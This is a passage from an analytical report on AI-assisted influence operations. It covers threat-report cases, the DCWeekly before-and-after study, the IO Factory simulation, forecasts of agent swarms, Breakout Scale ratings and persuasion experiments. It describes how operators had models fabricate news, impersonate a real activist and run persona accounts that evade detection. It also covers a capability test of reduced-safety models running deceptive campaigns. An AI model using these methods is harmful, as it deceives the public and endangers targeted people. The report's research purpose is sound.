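The operators sometimes had Claude rewrite one source story with opposite political slants for different audiences. They also added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries, leaving out the original context. Anthropic concluded that the network was a business whose politics changed with the customer, though it could not confirm who the customers were.

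The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed mainly at the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Of these, 318, fewer than 4 per cent, were about Congo. They usually took the Congolese government's side on mineral deals and on its conflict with Rwanda, and the page that carried them was at one point the most shared in the operation. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in that conflict but found no evidence that a government directed the work. If customers were paying for the Congo articles, many of the others may have been published just to make the sites look like newspapers.

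Central control made the network cheap but also conspicuous. All the sites shared the same hosting, and on 11 September 2025 several of them published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers.

A rough sum shows how little the writing may have cost. The newsletter natural20, in *mythos 5 just got released*, gives the June 2026 price of Claude Fable 5 as $50 per million tokens of output and $10 per million tokens of input. The operators did not use Fable, but thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes it as more expensive than Opus 4.8, so its price is a reasonable ceiling. At about 1,000 tokens an article, the output comes to

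$$8{,}913 \times 1{,}000 \times \frac{\$50}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$446$$

If each prompt contained 2,000 tokens of source text and instructions, the input would add about $178, for a total of roughly $624. Paying people to rewrite the articles would have cost between $6,300 and $42,500, or 10 to 68 times as much, if each article took half an hour and the writers earned the $1.41 to $9.53 an hour that Musser found for Russian trolls. This comparison is only an illustration, since the token counts and the half-hour are guesses, and it leaves out rejected drafts and the pay of whoever built the software.

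At the average American price the Cambridge researchers found for verifying an account, the network's roughly 320 X accounts would have added about $83. Together, the text and accounts may have cost less than $1,000. For comparison, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed about 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. At that rate, the agency would have needed about nine weeks to match LKM's total, and its items included memes and comments as well as longer pieces.

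### One person, a thousand accounts, one stolen identity

One person in Gaibandha District ran the Bangladeshi operation with no agency behind it. This person rotated through 29 Claude accounts and wrote a program that requested 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator in each batch. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about a hundred batches. Other software turned the material into audio and video and queued it on YouTube well in advance.

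The stories promoted the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents or of wanting Taliban-style rule. The intended viewers were rural supporters with limited literacy. The operator wanted stories simple enough that "even village people understand" and noted that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved.

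LKM's operators mostly distorted real news. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude invent the news, which is simpler to automate because there is no source article to find and there are no facts to preserve. But stories queued weeks ahead can't reflect later events, so a false story about politics may look out of date by the time it appears.

In the Malaysian case, Claude was more useful for programming than for writing. Anthropic linked the operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to an election-manipulation platform. Claude helped the operators build software to manage about 1,000 fake X accounts. They also built a system that used census data and millions of voter records to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies.

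The platform also had a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse. Claude rewrote real Malaysian reporting for it several times, and the site republished Russian and Chinese state media without attribution. The operators produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude had looked for evidence of the allegations and found none.

Users of the platform could set how many artificial views a target should receive, and someone requested a million for the prime minister's account. A dashboard counted the likes and views from the fake accounts. It showed figures in the millions for one senior official, which Anthropic could not verify. A client who saw only the dashboard could easily mistake the platform's activity for real popularity.

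Anthropic linked the operation that impersonated an activist to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and to its political front. The operators shared an AI agent. Each of its workspaces had long-term memory files with lists of approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, so the agent could keep producing material without someone directing every session.

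The operators had the agent copy a real activist's Telegram account. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, and the operators told it in Persian that it was now the activist. It then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic could tell, did not know the account was AI-assisted. The impersonation accounts once sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at the same time.

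The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and sorted other people by city, occupation, politics and arrest history. Files like these are dangerous for people whose government jails its opponents, even if every message in the conversation was true.

People still did much of the work. A committee approved material, and correctors passed drafts to managers. At least four of the people involved worked for the front's official media outlets. The impersonation depended on the trust that the activist's contacts already had in him, which Claude could not have generated.

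### From writing posts to deciding when accounts act

In all these cases, the operators might still decide which post to answer and when. The operators of an influence business that Anthropic exposed in April 2025 left that decision to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the business ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political alignment.

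When a real user posted something, Claude decided whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, based on the persona and the client's aims. Claude wrote any comments in the appropriate language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and judged the resulting images.

This automation differs from the Bangladeshi program, which produced the same batch whatever was happening. Choosing when to act used to require a person who read the feed and remembered how each persona would behave. The option to ignore a post also matters, because an account that reacts to everything soon looks like a bot.

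The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. The operators promoted moderate political views through long-term contact, which is hard to tell from ordinary participation. They weren't trying to go viral, and no post did. The clients' narratives resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm a link to any state. Anthropic called the system semi-autonomous because people chose the clients and set the objectives, and it expected more such operations as agents improved.

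### DCWeekly before and after it adopted AI

Threat reports rarely compare an operation's results with what the same operators achieved without a model. Such a comparison is possible for DCWeekly, a site that posed as a Washington news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles from elsewhere. On 20 September the wording became original, and one of the first new articles carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared 22,889 articles from before and after the change, covering April to November 2023.

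| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | The Gateway Pundit and RT | Fox News and Russian state media |
| Daily output, relative to the busier earlier period | 1 | 2.4 |
| Topic diversity (entropy) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Classifier score for guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Classifier score for crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Classifier score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Classifier score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

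The site had been less active in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as their baseline. This makes the figure of 2.4 a more conservative estimate than it might have been. The operators seem to have used AI to select stories as well as write them. Several articles contained leaked scores, such as a 75 for a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency, with an explanation of why the story was significant.

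To measure diversity, the researchers had a statistical model estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of topic $i$. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article spreads over more of them. Because the researchers averaged the entropy of individual articles, the increase shows mainly that each article mixed more topics. It is weaker evidence that the site as a whole covered more ground, but the wider range of sources suggests that it did. A model made those sources usable, since it could translate Russian material and add a cynical tone to mainstream American news.

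By the classifier's scores, coverage of guns and crime rose considerably between June and October 2023, even after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The control matters because Hamas attacked Israel between those dates, which could have increased coverage of guns.

To test whether the articles had become less persuasive, the researchers picked ten about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults, 880 of whom they included in the analysis. Articles from both periods raised readers' agreement with their main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was also not significant.

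The older articles were copied from professional writers of partisan news, so matching them was an achievement for a model of that time. But the sample was small, with only ten articles from each period, all about one war. Wack and colleagues also could not rule out that something else in the operation, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time.

The site probably existed to spread invented stories, and the model helped the operators fill the rest of it with rewritten news so that it would look like a believable newspaper. Wack and colleagues describe the rewritten news as a backdrop for more than a dozen invented stories, including one that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts.

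### A simulated campaign

Researchers can't ethically run an influence operation on a real population to see which stage makes it effective, so Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated social network in *IO Factory*. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, chose actions and wrote posts for 10,000 "civilians" and 1,000 "operators". A hidden manager, also run by the model, watched the campaign's progress and sent the operators guidance.

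The campaign ran through ten phases: reconnaissance, narrative design, infrastructure, content production, laundering (relaying material to obscure its source), integration into existing conversations, amplification, absorption, adaptation and evaluation. The operators could not post publicly during the first two phases. In the adaptation phase, the manager could revise its guidance and send the campaign back to an earlier phase.

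Each civilian had beliefs on a scale from 0 to 10. When a civilian encountered a post, a model acting as judge assessed it, and the software changed the belief by

$$\Delta = p\,\tau\,u\,r\,\lambda\,d\,\gamma$$

Here $p$ is how persuasive the judge found the post, $\tau$ is the civilian's trust in its source, $u$ is how readily that civilian changes their mind, and $r$ is a weight that shrinks when the same post is repeated. The last three factors are how fast this belief can change ($\lambda$), the direction the post pushes it ($d$) and the judge's confidence ($\gamma$). Because the factors are multiplied, a post from a source the civilian doesn't trust at all has no effect, even if it is well written.

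The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with a control run that had the same civilians but no operators or manager. They then subtracted the change in the control run from the change in the campaign run. By this measure, support for eating insects rose by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130. In a separate campaign, trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. All three results were statistically significant.

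The campaign against institutions shifted beliefs more often and further than the campaign about insects and Russia. About 90 per cent of the encounters the judge assessed in that campaign changed a belief, compared with roughly 30 per cent in the other. Most of the change came during amplification, whereas in the campaign about insects and Russia most came when the operators first published their material.

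Olejnik and colleagues say that these numbers do not estimate real-world persuasion. The formula assumes that posts a model rates as persuasive will change people's beliefs, so some change was almost certain to appear. The operators also made up one in eleven of the accounts, a far larger share than most real operations could achieve. The simulation is more useful for tracing a change in belief back through every post that contributed to it, which nobody can do on a real platform. It also shows that one openly available model can play every role in a long campaign. The researchers completed a run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators.

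### The forecast of swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) predicts that operations will develop into swarms of AI agents. It defines a malicious swarm as a group of agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

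The main danger the paper describes is false consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, and give more weight to voices that seem independent. A swarm could supply those voices in many communities at once for months, using each one's slang. Its operators could test thousands of versions of a message and spread the ones that did best. Current detectors look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence, so agents that write and post in varied ways would be harder to catch.

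Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on conditions such as whether platforms reward engagement, and that people may respond by relying more on verified news outlets. A swarm may also have trouble improving itself, because its operators can easily measure likes and replies but not whether anybody has changed their mind. They might end up with accounts that are popular but not persuasive.

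Several known operations have some of the five properties. The agent that impersonated the activist had long-term memory, and the Bangladeshi program ran with little supervision. The influence business of 2025 comes closest to having all five. Its persistent personas responded to real users on two platforms, though Anthropic did not report that the system learned from its results. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, wrote in October that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running operations at scale. They expect mixed teams first, in which people contribute local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms while models supply volume, translation and consistent personas. Most of the cases Anthropic published a month earlier roughly fit that description.

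Laboratory evidence goes further. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites work in which agents based on language models reproduced the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. IO Factory's findings are similar, but they are not independent support because three of its researchers also co-wrote the swarm paper.

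Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes the most direct test. A model has to run a campaign lasting several weeks in a simulated social media environment, where it can open accounts, post and track the results. The simulation bans some accounts and limits how fast others can act. In one scenario the model tries to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and in the other it tries to inflame social divisions. Anthropic used versions of its models with reduced safety training, to measure what they could do rather than what they would agree to do.

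In July 2026 Anthropic judged that a version of Claude Opus 5 of this kind was well below the ability needed to run an autonomous operation. Its median scores were 23.5 out of 32 on the voting scenario and 26 on the divisions scenario. The model released in September scored 29.5 and 28.5, in the range Anthropic associates with running a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight.

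Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive. The scores were so near the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Anthropic's threshold also requires a model to build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs for the long term without the target noticing. Claude played both the operator and the targets, so the test could not show whether a real person would come to trust one of these accounts.

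## How far the known operations have reached

Threat reports, unlike simulations, offer some evidence about real audiences, because OpenAI and Anthropic use the Breakout Scale to rate most of the operations they expose. The two companies published at least 15 ratings between February and October 2026. Three are in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), and the highest rating is in its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October.

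| Category | Operation | Rated by | Where its material went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Dark Clark (Russian, in Latin America) | OpenAI, October | Press stories that drew a politician's reaction; hoaxes that governments denied |
| Four | Bogus Bylines (Iranian) | OpenAI, October | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Four | Radio operation in the Central African Republic (Russian) | Anthropic, September | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram and local news outlets |
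| Four, low end | No Bell (probably Russian, in Africa) | OpenAI, February | African news sites |
| Four, low end | Trolling Stone (several countries, in Argentina) | OpenAI, February | Regional news outlets |
| Three, top end | Fish Food (probably Russian) | OpenAI, February | X and Telegram accounts, some with large followings |
| Three | Iranian state institutions | Anthropic, September | Several platforms, including channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards |
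| Three | Bangladeshi fake news | Anthropic, September | Accounts on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok |
| Three | Network linked to the UAE | Anthropic, September | About 300 accounts on several platforms |
| Three, low end | International Burke Institute (Russian) | OpenAI, August | Small official accounts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
| Two | LKM network | Anthropic, September | Its own sites and X accounts |
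| Two | Malaysian election platform | Anthropic, September | Its own fake accounts and news site |
| Two | Network linked to the MEK | Anthropic, September | The group's own media and amplifier accounts |
| One | Tech and Tariffs (Chinese) | OpenAI, June | X posts with little or no response |
| One | Kenyan network | Anthropic, September | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |

Ten of the 15 operations stayed at Category Three or below, and most of what they posted drew little response. In Tech and Tariffs, a campaign against American trade and technology policy, linked X accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data. OpenAI found no sign that any genuine account with a large following had shared the claim.

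All five operations in Categories Four and Five got their material into news outlets or onto the radio. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years and has likewise seen that those placing material in real outlets tend to reach further than those relying on fake accounts.

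Part of this pattern follows from how Nimmo defined the scale. Category Four means mainstream media carried the message, so an operation with one article in a regional newspaper outranks one with a huge following on X. OpenAI put the Fish Food operation in Category Three, though one post from the operation had more than 150,000 views. No Bell is in Category Four, but OpenAI gave no readership figures for its articles. The ratings are better evidence of where a message appeared than of how many people saw it.

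The two companies also seem to apply the scale differently. Nimmo's criteria put posts that appear on several platforms but don't spread in Category Two, where both the Bangladeshi operation and the UAE-linked network seem to belong. Anthropic put both in Category Three. It found no evidence that the Bangladeshi material had reached anyone beyond the accounts that carried it, and it based the UAE-linked network's rating on the network's activity on several platforms.

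Some operations don't need an audience. OpenAI gave no rating to China's "cyber special operations", in which one unit claimed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150, or 0.3 per cent, got more than 300 shares or comments. But the operators also targeted individual dissidents. They claimed to have provoked a critic named Hui Bo into arguments on X, filed thousands of complaints about his replies and set up dozens of accounts that looked like his. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, X had restricted his account, and impostors appeared in the search results for his name. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction.

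### Dark Clark

OpenAI named this operation after Mia Clark, an invented woman who appeared to run the Social Research Center. The centre described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that Russian operators used Clark's name to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work. The researchers apparently did not know who employed them. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research.

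The Burke Institute had filled its website with copied scholarship, which investigators could detect. Paying for real research avoids that problem but costs more. OpenAI called the centre the most complex front identity it had disrupted, but the operation's best-known hoaxes don't seem to have depended on the centre.

One operation began in Peru in May 2026. The operators said they had emailed schools in Lima from an address that seemed to belong to the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s. Russian propaganda uses Bandera to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state, and many Poles blame his movement for wartime massacres. The operators told their superiors that some schools had complied and sent back photographs.

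The operators also claimed to have placed stories about the events in the Peruvian and Polish press. OpenAI found matching stories, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The scheme was clever because, if the operators' reports are accurate, they got real teachers to stage the extremism they wanted to complain about and did not have to invent it.

Other hoaxes used sound and video. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In March, the outlet Lupa Media reported on a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company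 claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water in La Paz, which the government denied.

OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first time it had given that rating to an operation it disrupted. On Nimmo's scale, a Five requires a celebrity or politician to repeat the message, and the Polish politician's reaction probably qualifies. The Bolivian denial is weaker grounds, since a government that denies a rumour is not really promoting it. The operation could arguably be a Category Six, which covers concrete action, if schools really held the events, but the evidence for that is the operators' reports to their bosses, and OpenAI found that they also took credit for things they had nothing to do with.

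### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to editors. They used ChatGPT to polish long English-language articles, write the pitches and draft internal reports. The articles that OpenAI found appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. About a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles. Most were small or medium-sized outlets, but one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

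Those follower counts don't show how many people read the articles, which often drew few comments or reactions. NPR identified the British site Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos as two of the places where the personas appeared. Daily Kos staff do not review community posts before they go up, so the personas did not have to deceive an editor to publish there.

The same people also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The comparison is useful because the operators, model and cause were the same, although the definition of Category Four explains some of the difference in ratings. OpenAI thought the work looked like a commercial contractor's but couldn't identify the contractor or the client.

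### Editors had published such articles before

Johnson presented the two October cases as the first high-impact operations that OpenAI had reported, and wrote that few rise above a 1 or 2. That fairly described OpenAI's early reports. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* says that none of the five operations in the first report, in May 2024, rated above 2. The description was out of date by October 2026. OpenAI had already put two operations at the low end of Category Four in February, so only the Category Five rating was new. OpenAI rated seven of the operations in the table, six of them above Category Two.

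In No Bell, one of the February cases, a ChatGPT user who was probably in Russia wrote long articles about African politics. The user's manager sent back edits and detailed feedback in Russian. The articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said was meant to annoy President Trump's team.

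Many of the articles were published under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database. His photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. The papers that published him, including South Africa's *Sunday Independent*, could have run the same searches. The operation did much worse on Facebook, where its most popular page had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none.

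Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its operators worked from Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and probably other countries. They set up Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, where they posted general news alongside articles about Rudnev translated from Russian. They also commented on their own articles. Under their instructions, each fake account was to post 20 times a day.

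They also attacked the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru", by complaining about its coverage under its posts about music. The operation's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. The operation rated Category Four only because some regional news outlets ran its articles, and OpenAI could not establish how the outlets came to run them.

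### Radio and state media

In the Central African Republic, the Wagner-founded station Radio Lengo Songo broadcast the Russian operation's material every day on 98.9 FM in the capital, Bangui, so the operation did not need to persuade an editor to run it. The operation promoted Russia and the country's government and attacked France and the local opposition. Its operator also forged documents that appeared to come from the Central African gendarmerie and defence ministry.

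The local news outlets that also carried the material support the rating of Four better than the radio broadcasts do. The propagandists' own side founded the station, so strictly speaking its broadcasts were the source of the message and don't count as a breakout. Still, radio gave the operation regular access to listeners, which few of the fake-account networks had.

Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which outlasted the group's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, and reportedly came under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Politology may also have run Dark Clark, whose operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for work that others had linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs.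 Lautman adds that the research group All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology ran Dark Clark. If it did, two of the five highest-rated operations came from one organisation that had been running influence operations since before ChatGPT existed.

Anthropic did not rate the four users who wrote for Russian state media, but it found that, among its cases, content distributed by state outlets had the widest genuine reach. One user, an employee of a state-owned outlet, used Claude to turn newswire copy and material from the intelligence service and defence ministry into captions, tickers and voiceover scripts. At least some of that text went on air. Other published text that matched Claude's output had a modest reach, such as a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. Anthropic could not tell how much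 of the outlets' output involved Claude, so the size of RT's or Sputnik's audience is a poor guide to how many people received text that Claude had written.

### How much AI contributed

OpenAI thought the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The evidence suggests that AI played an even smaller role in Dark Clark. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it.

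The operators used AI to translate, to produce fake leaked documents and to write scripts for audio recordings. But a person could have written the email to the Lima schools in a few minutes. The recording from the Bolivian water company didn't require voice cloning, because listeners didn't know what the employee should sound like. Imitating a real consul is harder, so AI could matter more there.

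ChatGPT probably helped the Iranian operation more. Its operators wrote their prompts mostly in Persian and needed long English articles that an editor would accept. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped them produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Without a model, they might have had to hire a good translator, at greater cost.

AI mainly saved labour for the Russian state-media desks. They already had editors, channels and audiences, and Claude let one employee do far more. That fits what happened at DCWeekly, where output rose without becoming more persuasive.

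The rise in OpenAI's ratings since 2024 doesn't show that AI has made operations more effective. An experienced organisation that starts using ChatGPT for its paperwork already has contacts and methods. OpenAI then records a Category Five operation that uses AI, although the operation might have reached that category without AI. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones.

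### Seven posts from one prompt

Fish Food, the third operation rated in OpenAI's February report, is close to an experiment on why some posts spread. It was linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The operation's main user had ChatGPT write batches of comments in English, which then appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar.

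In one case, a single prompt produced seven tweets. OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower count was more likely to explain the difference than the fact that AI had written the posts.

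The numbers mostly fit. The ratios between the two posts are

$$\frac{150{,}000}{57} \approx 2{,}600 \quad \text{for views}, \qquad \frac{600{,}000}{827} \approx 725 \quad \text{for followers.}$$

If views rose in proportion to followers, the larger account would have had about 41,000 views. It had at least 150,000, roughly 3.6 times as many. So follower count can account for most of the gap but not all of it. The rest might come from X's recommendation system, reposts by other large accounts, the time of day, or differences in wording among the seven tweets. Two posts at the extremes of a batch aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

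The bigger problem with the comparison is that ChatGPT wrote all the posts, so AI authorship can't explain why one did better than another. To learn whether AI-written posts do better or worse than human ones, a researcher would need both kinds from the same accounts. Fish Food does show that access to a model doesn't guarantee an audience, because the same prompt produced posts for an account with a large following and for one that almost nobody read.

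The network's plans went beyond tweets. The same user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large public events. Other prompts covered the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon and a campaign in Madagascar that might inflame protests. The most expensive project was budgeted at up to $600,000 a year, far more than the text would cost. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the plans.

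### Whether the fear was overblown

In October 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that fears of AI making misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to individuals were overblown. They argued that there was already far more misinformation than anyone could read, and that most people saw little of it because they didn't seek it out. Propagandists could already produce polished fakes but often didn't bother, since their audience didn't choose content for its quality. Earlier research had found limited effects from targeted political messages, and the sender of a tailored message would still have to get it in front of the right person.

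The ratings from 2026 support the first argument well. Most of the LKM network's thousands of articles drew little visible response, and China's 50,000 posts drew no more.

The second argument has held up less well, because text has to convince editors as well as the public. The Iranian and African articles suggest that fluent writing helps persuade an editor who needs copy about Iran or Angola. Much of the research on who consumes misinformation also comes from the United States and Western Europe, and it may not apply well to Bangui, where the message came over the radio. Whether a model can change the minds of people who do read its output or talk to it is a separate question, and research since 2023 has made the third argument harder to sustain.

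In December 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton published an analysis of 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world, drawn from a database kept by the magazine *Wired*. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. One American candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid arrest. For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making the same fakes without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would often have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database had been made with an actor and wrongly labelled as AI.

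They concluded that political misinformation was not mainly an AI problem, because people believe even crude falsehoods that suit them. Dark Clark's hoaxes fit that conclusion. But a list of known deepfakes is a poor guide to AI-written text. Someone may notice a strange voice or face and report it, whereas a competent AI-written article looks like any other. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024, but that figure has the same weakness. If the Godsin articles had been on Facebook, a fact-checker might have marked them false without knowing that ChatGPT had written them.

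Ben Nimmo, who had devised the Breakout Scale and by 2024 was investigating influence operations for OpenAI, agreed with the sceptics that distribution was the main obstacle. He told NPR, in a story KQED carried as *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, that AI could increase volume and improve translation but did not solve that problem. He also warned against complacency. Goldstein, who had co-written the 2023 forecast, urged companies to share data, since operators work across many services at once. The sceptics were right that cheap text would not by itself win an audience, and the operations that have since reached the press did so by methods that predate AI. The warnings still look sound too, because those methods work and AI makes them cheaper to use.

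### Elections in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent attempt to influence a national vote came in Moldova. Before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, the former Sputnik Moldova editor who used Claude amplified fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. Sandu's party won about half the vote and kept its majority. The claims did not decide the election, but they may have had a small effect, since nobody knows how the party would have done without them.

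Other campaigns were preparing for future elections. The Kenyan operator had Claude write posts claiming that the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 general election. Anthropic concluded that the posts failed to reach real people. It also did not find that the Malaysian platform's material had spread beyond the platform's own network.

Both companies' evidence on the US midterms of November 2026 stops before election day. LKM's sites and the data-centre campaign both targeted Americans, among others. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" for the data-centre posts. The Iranian articles came closer to reaching a real American audience. They kept appearing until October, and one of the invented journalists posted on Daily Kos, whose readers are mostly Democrats. But the articles were about the conflict with Iran, and OpenAI did not link them to any candidate.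 These findings make it unlikely that any of the three operations had much effect on the midterms, but they do not rule out others that used open-weight models or started in the final weeks.

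## Whether arguments written by models change minds

Researchers can't tell from views and shares whether an influence operation persuaded the people it reached, so they study persuasion with randomised experiments, in which they control who gets the argument.

A typical experiment begins by asking people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then assigns each person at random to a treatment group, which gets the argument, or to a control group, which might chat with a model about something unrelated to politics. Everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards:

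$$\text{effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

Because people are assigned to groups at random, the groups should be alike in everything except the argument. The first rating lets researchers account for each person's starting view, which makes the estimate more precise. A follow-up survey weeks or months later shows how much of the effect has lasted. The result is an average, so an effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed sides.

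The argument can take several forms. A static text is written in advance and can't respond to the reader. In an open conversation, the person has agreed to discuss the topic and can see that the other party is taking a side. In a covert conversation, the person is using a chatbot for something else and the chatbot adds the argument to its replies.

Early experiments mostly used static text. *AI Model GPT-3 (dis)informs Us Better than Humans*, a 2023 paper cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that GPT-3 could write more convincing disinformation than people. In a 2024 study by Goldstein and others, 43.5 per cent of people shown propaganda written by GPT-3 agreed with its thesis, compared with 24.4 per cent of a control group, according to *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026).

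### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study of open conversations is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025. In three experiments, they collected 76,977 responses from British adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

Some people read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking with it. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41 per cent) further than its message did, and one with GPT-4.5 moved it 3.6 points (52 per cent) further, so each model's message moved opinion by about 7 points.

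The researchers then varied the model, its training and its instructions.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most promising of several replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| The same software (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
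| Information about the person | 0.4 |

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than post-training did. Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Hackenburg and colleagues built the reply-picking software by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Fine-tuning models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations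 gave no significant gain.

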